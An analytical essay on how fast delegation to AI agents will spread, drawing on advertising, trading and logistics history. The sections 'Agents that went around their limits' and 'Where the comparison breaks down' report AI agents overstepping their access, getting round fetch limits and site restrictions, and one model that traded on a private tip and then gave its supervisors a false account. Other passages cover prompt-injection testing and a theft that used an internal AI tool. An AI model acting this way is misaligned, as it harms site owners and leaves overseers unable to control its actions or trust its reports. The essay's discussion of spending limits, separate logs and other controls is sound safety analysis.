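An advertiser that uses Meta's Advantage+ delegates to the company that sells it the ads. An advertiser's own agent could instead compare offers from many publishers, if it can communicate with their systems. In October 2025 a group of advertising companies, including Yahoo and the supply-side platform PubMatic, launched the Ad Context Protocol, a shared format for this communication. It builds on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

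Suppose the tent maker from the earlier examples has $20,000 to advertise to hikers in April. Its agent sends a publisher's system a brief in ordinary language. The system replies with suitable packages of ad space and their prices. The agent chooses one, commits the money and later requests the results.

OpenRTB, a format introduced in 2010, lets programs bid on one ad impression at a time. The Ad Context Protocol covers the whole deal, including the choice of publisher, which people largely continued to make themselves after bidding became automatic. But a company's support for the protocol is weak evidence that it has delegated that choice, because an agent that drafts a plan for a media buyer to approve can send the same messages as one that spends the money without approval.

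### Why Meta gave an agent less to do

Meta's engineers have described taking autonomy away from an agent whose job was to add new columns of data to the company's content recommendation systems. Each column needs matching changes in three collections of code, written in three programming languages, and passes through up to six stages before any data arrives.

The engineers first gave a single agent all the rules for every stage. Rath, Jindal and Verma (2026) write in *The Thin Orchestrator* that "it worked in demos" but began to hallucinate in production. The agent had the right information but mixed it up, for example by naming a field according to the rules of a different system. Another single-agent design they tried succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time when somebody wrote special instructions for each job, and 10 to 20 percent without them.

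They replaced the single agent with a router, a fixed program of 1,300 lines that directs 14 narrow agents. For each request, the router goes through the same seven steps:

1. Read the instructions for the agent that handles this kind of job.
2. Check whether the column already exists.
3. Ask the user for any required details.
4. Work out the remaining details from existing settings.
5. Check for active warnings and for people who must review the change.
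6. Hand the job to the agent.
7. Report the result or any errors.

Only step 6 uses an AI model, and the agent sees only the material for its own specialty. The engineers' explanation is that too much information in one place causes mistakes, and a study they cite from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gives this some support. In that study, groups of coordinated agents kept 65.3 percent accuracy on batches of 80 tasks, while single agents fell to 16.6 percent.

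*Meta splits one AI agent into 14 specialists after it hallucinated* (Rijo, 2026) reports that preparing a column used to take up to four days and now takes less than an hour. Rijo reported three days later that about two-thirds of the system's changes go through without significant human edits, so roughly a third still need substantial correction. The figure counts edits, not approvals, so a person may have read every change. The AI no longer controls the order of the work, but it still writes the code.

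Agents did more damage elsewhere at Meta. *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters investigation, describes a plan to let agents do much of the routine work of thousands of employees. Internal documents recorded large destructive operations by agents that a person would be unlikely to carry out. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40 percent in a year, and the time engineers spent dealing with them rose by up to 70 percent.

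Over the same period, the number of code changes to Meta's internal platforms rose by 220 percent. If the figures for changes and incidents cover the same systems, incidents per change fell by more than half. But the number of changes that reached users as new or improved features grew by only 36 percent, so most of the extra changes produced nothing for users. Meta had also cut about 10 percent of its staff in May, so the agents may not be responsible for all the extra repair work. Mark Zuckerberg cancelled a second round of cuts hours before the first, so the problems that followed the first round cannot have changed his mind.

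### Agents that went around their limits

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a review of things Claude had done without authority during tests and in the company's own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
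- It found a way to data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in the tool it had for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name any of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September. It also stopped giving Claude live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

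These failures differ from those of trading programs. Knight Capital's Power Peg code kept buying because it never received a signal to stop, but it did not work around an obstacle. An execution algorithm with a price limit cannot buy above the limit, because it has no other means of placing an order. An agent with a web browser and a command line has many ways to reach a goal, so blocking one may only lead it to use another.

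The automatic check in Claude Code has caught this behaviour too. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. When someone else asked for permission to read billing records, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check stopped both actions only because it examined what each would do as well as which tool Claude was using.

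### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

An agent can also do harm for an attacker while staying within its authority. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that their methods also included a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the AI tool helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its coins.

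Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt its systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials after the theft. By October 31 it had replaced 98 percent of the affected tokens. The theft is weak evidence that AI agents are easier to fool than employees, because the attackers also fooled people with a fake job interview.

Attackers have used much simpler tricks on agents. Tina describes people who told Meta's customer service AI that somebody had stolen their account, then asked it to send the verification code to an email address they controlled. The AI was authorized to help locked-out users but could not reliably tell who was asking.

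In another method, called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to try this against programming agents in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check on, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. Both companies have released newer models since. Zero successes in 720 attempts also doesn't rule out rare failures, which matter more when an agent reads thousands of pages a day.

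### The share that nobody measures

No one yet measures the share of consequential decisions that agents carry out without a person's approval, and counts of actions can be a very misleading substitute. Suppose a shop's agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, of which 990 look up orders and 10 grant refunds. If an employee approves only the refunds, a person takes part in 1 percent of the calls, although no money leaves without approval. If employees instead take part in every lookup and the refunds go out overnight without approval, the figure is 99 percent.

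Anthropic's sample has the same gap. Anthropic classed 0.8 percent of the tool calls, about 8,000, as irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The sample doesn't show how many of those a person approved, because the 27 percent of all calls that appeared to have no person involved could include all of them or none. It also leaves out agents built on other companies' models and doesn't show how much money or harm was at stake in each call.

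Economists at the US futures regulator could work out how much trading was automated because exchange records showed whether a person or a computer had entered each order. Companies have no shared system for recording whether a person or an AI agent issued a refund, sent an email or changed code.

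## What do the three histories suggest about how fast AI agent delegation will spread?

People will probably delegate small, frequent tasks with easily checked results to AI agents within a few years, but keep making large or irreversible decisions themselves for much longer. The histories are only a rough guide, because they cover three industries and software far narrower than an AI agent.

### Why it could take decades

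The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It separates inventing an AI method from building products, people and firms deciding to use them, and the wider spread through society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades, even if a new method arrives suddenly. Electricity barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners rearranged them around production lines.

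How fast delegation spreads depends a lot on how much harm agents' mistakes do while they are learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any person within hours because it learned by playing against itself, where losing did no harm. Driverless cars also improved through practice and correction, but took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill. Mistakes in booking travel or answering customers are less dangerous, but they do enough harm that companies cannot let agents learn freely on real customers.

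Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably. They helped write a 2026 paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Suppose two agents each handle 90 out of 100 refund requests correctly. One fails only on requests in foreign currency, while the other fails on ten at random. A shop can send foreign-currency requests to an employee and leave the rest to the first agent, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

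Results are also hard to measure. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions were partly based on the doctor's own diagnosis. Advertisers made a similar mistake when they credited ads with sales that would have happened anyway.

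People may also have access to a product without using it. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose its more careful "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release. About 12 percent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Malpractice liability and professional rules discourage doctors from letting AI decide.

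For many agents, nobody has settled who pays for a mistake, which gives a hospital or bank good reason to wait. But unclear liability did not hold back automated advertising, where buyers often paid for errors they could not see.

### Why it could take years

UPS spent more than ten years and $295 million on software that does one job, whereas a company that uses a general agent for invoices can try it on refunds the same week. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that more general methods have cut the work of building some products, such as translation software, but they doubt this will happen for tasks where errors have serious consequences.

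Many of the connections agents need already exist. In 1987 Thomas Peterffy's engineers had to build a robot to type orders into a Nasdaq terminal, but an agent can fill in a web form, send an email or make a phone call.

Agents can also build the missing connections, as Optiver's agents did for new exchanges. Better information and testing helped that project as much as a better model, so firms that already have good tests should be able to delegate sooner.

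Competition adds pressure to adopt AI. Danielsson, in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, argues that banks that deploy AI gain an immediate advantage and force their competitors to follow. McCallum, an AI consultant who used to work in trading, describes the same process on Wall Street in an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, writing that floor traders were competing less with computers than with other traders who used them.

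Jon Danielsson, who directs a research centre on financial risk at the London School of Economics, also thinks a bank's promise to keep humans in the loop is not credible if AI saves a lot of money. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, although they expect slow change overall. They predict that a person who has to approve every action will end up approving them without really checking, or that the company will lose business to a less careful rival.

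Both sides also expect organisations to give AI simple tasks first and harder ones later, but they disagree about the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think this order is a safeguard, because a system without common sense would fail the early tests. Danielsson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, sees a version of the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. He points out that most financial data come from ordinary days, so "when AI is needed the most, it knows the least". The histories support Danielsson, because London's dispatch software got through months of partial trials but collapsed in full use.

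### Capability, revenue and authority

A slow start does not settle how fast delegation to AI agents will spread. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first without following the path of earlier technologies. UPS's rollout looked slow for years before it sped up.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.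 Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

Use at work also grew faster than expected, but from a low base. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Todd also agrees with the majority who expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

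The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) grades famous predictions and shows a similar gap. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures included predictions that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would make radiologists obsolete. This is weak evidence, since the site picks the most publicized predictions and has settled only five.

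Capability, revenue and authority grow for different reasons. Suppose a law firm pays $200 a month for each of its 100 lawyers to use an AI assistant. The AI company earns $20,000 a month whether the lawyers check every line or let the assistant file documents by itself. If a new model makes half as many mistakes, the assistant's capability has improved, but its authority stays the same until the firm changes its rules.

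An agent's authority can also increase suddenly without the model improving, as it did when Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code. Better models should make such changes more common, because users have less reason to check work that is usually right. But improving the models does not determine who is liable for the remaining errors.

### Where the comparison breaks down

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) argues that AI differs from earlier technology mainly because it makes decisions as well as giving people better information. The history of trading does not support such a sharp division, because Peterffy's programs were already choosing and sending trades in the 1980s.

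The more important difference is how many things the software can do. An execution algorithm makes only a few kinds of choice, so a firm can set limits on each and test the program on past trades. An agent with a web browser can do almost anything its user could do online, and nobody can list every case in advance. Danielsson adds that a broad instruction such as "keep the system safe" leaves gaps that people fill with judgement. He describes a 2024 experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues told a language model to make money and obey securities law. When it received a private tip, it illegally traded on the tip and gave its supervisors a false account. That model is now old, but in an October 2026 review, Anthropic found newer models getting around restrictions on real websites.

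Generality therefore pushes in both directions. It makes an agent quick to try on a new task and hard to trust with one.

Trading was also unusually easy to automate. McCallum describes it as a world full of numbers in which people "were doing jobs that were meant for computers". Many of the tasks companies now want to give agents involve vague requests, unwritten habits and customers who change their minds, so delegation of those tasks may spread more slowly than automated trading did.

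The choice of industries introduces another bias, because automation advanced far in all three. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up notes that air traffic control, by contrast, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. A sample that included such cases would show slower adoption.

### An illustrative forecast

Suppose agents now carry out 10 percent of some kind of decision without a person's approval. If the log-odds of that share grow at a constant rate, the time it takes to reach 50 percent is:

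Years to reach half = ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ growth rate = 2.2 ÷ growth rate

The table uses two rates from the earlier comparison and a third, 1.0, that is somewhat slower than UPS's rollout.

| Growth rate per year | Similar to | Share after 1 year | Share after 5 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | Programmatic advertising | 12% | 21% | 12 |
| 0.29 | Metals futures | 13% | 32% | 8 |
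| 1.0 | UPS's drivers | 23% | 94% | 2 |

The starting share matters as much as the rate, and nobody has measured it. If agents now make 2 percent of the decisions, the three times become about 22, 13 and 4 years. If they make 27 percent, the share of tool calls in Anthropic's sample that showed no sign of human involvement, the times become about 5.5, 3.4 and 1 year.

The slowest rate would be plausible if each company decides for itself, trials rarely turn into full use and courts take years to settle who is liable. The middle rate would become more likely if businesses widely adopted common formats for agents, as they did for ad bids, and insurers and regulators began to accept agents' logs as evidence. The fastest would require someone who can make the change for many people at once, such as an employer who tells staff to use agents or a software company that changes a default.

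One year of good data could show whether the fast case is happening, because its figure is 23 percent, compared with 12 and 13 percent in the two slower cases. Telling the slower cases apart would take several years.

One of Todd's forecasts falls between these rates. He expects people to use AI for 12 percent of work tasks by 2027, up from 5.7 percent at the end of 2025. If he means the end of 2027, the growth rate is about 0.4 a year. But his forecast counts any help from AI, and delegation usually comes later.

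A single rate for the whole economy would also hide large differences. Delegation is probably spreading at close to the fastest rate in programming, since programmers can test their results and a few companies supply most of the tools. The economy as a whole is more likely to resemble advertising, where thousands of firms made separate decisions.

### Which tasks will go first

The conditions that sped up earlier automation give a rough order for particular tasks.

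| Task | What favours delegation | What holds it back | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing code that has automatic tests | Quick feedback, and mistakes are easy to undo | Security risks | Already under way |
| Small refunds and rebookings | Low value and clear records | Customers who trick the agent | A few years |
| Freight quotes and routine purchases | Rivals who answer within seconds | Fraudulent suppliers | A few years |
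| Choosing where to advertise | Shared formats | Results that are hard to measure | Fast, perhaps faster than is wise |
| Dismissing staff | Lower costs | Law, appeals and harm to the worker | Slow where the law requires a person |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Shortage of doctors' time | Irreversible harm and liability | Slow |
| Very large payments | Little, since they are rare | One mistake can ruin a firm | People keep approving |

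This order is close to the advice in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis. He would give agents tasks that are bounded, observable, reversible and objectively checkable, but not final responsibility for safety-critical decisions, judgements about employment or law, irreversible financial transactions, or important work that nobody in the organisation can assess.

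Companies have good reason to follow most of this advice, because their own mistakes would hurt them. The exception is work that nobody can assess, where unseen errors don't discourage a company from delegating more. That is how advertisers came to buy so many fake clicks. Companies should be slower to delegate this kind of work than other work, but they may not be.

Delegation can also destroy a firm's ability to assess the work. Spinellis gives the example of Boeing, which outsourced large sections of its 787 aircraft and weakened its own ability to find and fix problems. The programme finished nearly three years late. If a firm replaces its bookkeepers with agents, after a few years none of its remaining staff may be able to tell whether the books are right.

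### Borrowing trading's controls

Many proposed controls for agents resemble those already used in trading. Spinellis recommends spending limits, restricted access, review before important steps and a record of every action. Narayanan and Kapoor add circuit breakers and least privilege, the security rule that a system should have only the access its task requires.

Agents need limits on their total actions as well as on each one. Suppose an agent can refund up to $100 at a time, and a fault makes it refund all 50,000 of a shop's customers. Every refund is within the limit, but the shop loses up to $5 million. A second limit of $2,000 a day would stop the agent once it had refunded that much. Knight Capital's router also caused its losses through millions of small orders.

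Limiting how fast agents can act would also help. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes a proposal by the economist Albert Kyle for traders to state how many shares they want and the fastest rate at which they will buy them. The exchange would then fill the order gradually. A similar limit on an agent would give people time to notice a mistake before it spread to thousands of customers.

An agent may look for a way around a limit, so the limit has to be enforced somewhere the agent cannot change it, such as in the bank's payment system. Records of the agent's work also need to be kept separately, so that the agent is not the only source of information about it. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson hid his trading losses. He controlled both his own trading and the office that recorded it.

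*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), a column on the blog Schneier on Security, suggests a universal identification system for agents, like the addresses that computers use on the internet. If payment systems and online shops marked agents' actions, as futures exchanges mark orders entered by computer, researchers could also use the records to measure how much people delegate, which would fill a gap in the evidence.

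Trading halts are harder to transfer. Peter Atanasoff, a marketing executive and former finance consultant, told IT Brew (2025) that ordinary marketplaces have no circuit breakers if companies' agents all start buying at once. Suppose a factory makes 50,000 kettles a month for 50 retailers. News of a tariff leads each retailer's agent to order a year's stock, and the factory receives orders for 600,000 kettles in one morning. Each order is within its retailer's limits, but no exchange runs this market, so nobody has the authority to pause it.

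Shared models could make such rushes more common. Frazier reports a warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that a future crisis might come from many institutions relying on one model or one data source. The economist Tyler Cowen replies that trading strategies will become more varied as the number of models grows. This is plausible, but portfolio insurers sold together in 1987 just by following similar rules, and agents built on different models may also reach the same decision if their owners give them the same goal.

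Testing could catch some problems earlier. Maximilian Goehmann, a doctoral researcher quoted in LSE's *AI and the stock market* (2025), wants regulators to run stress tests that feed trading systems duplicated prices, missing values and wrong times. He blames the flash crash on small data errors, but the official account does not support this. However, wrong data did bring down London's ambulance dispatch system, so the tests would be useful for agents too.

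### Failures that look like success

The strongest reason to doubt these controls is that many agent failures are hard to notice, more like ad fraud than flash crashes. People notice when an agent deletes a database, but a contract summary that leaves out an important clause still looks fine.

The column on Schneier on Security plays down such errors. If an agent books the wrong flight or pays too much for eggs, its owner will trust it less next time, so the column treats chains of agents setting each other off as the greater concern. But the owner learns only from mistakes that come to light, and may never notice that an agent paid 3 percent too much for a ticket. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction between transport, where people can usually trace harm to a faulty product, and social media, where they cannot and regulators have been slow to act.

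Random checks would catch some of these errors with little staff time. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 2 percent of them wrong. If staff check 150 at random, the chance that they find no errors is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. At ten minutes each, the checks take 25 hours a month, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to review every refund.

Other errors do not show up in any single case, just as eBay could not see the waste in its search ads until it ran an experiment. A company could test a sales agent by leaving a random tenth of its customers without one. But a manager who has replaced a team with agents has little reason to look for a bad result.
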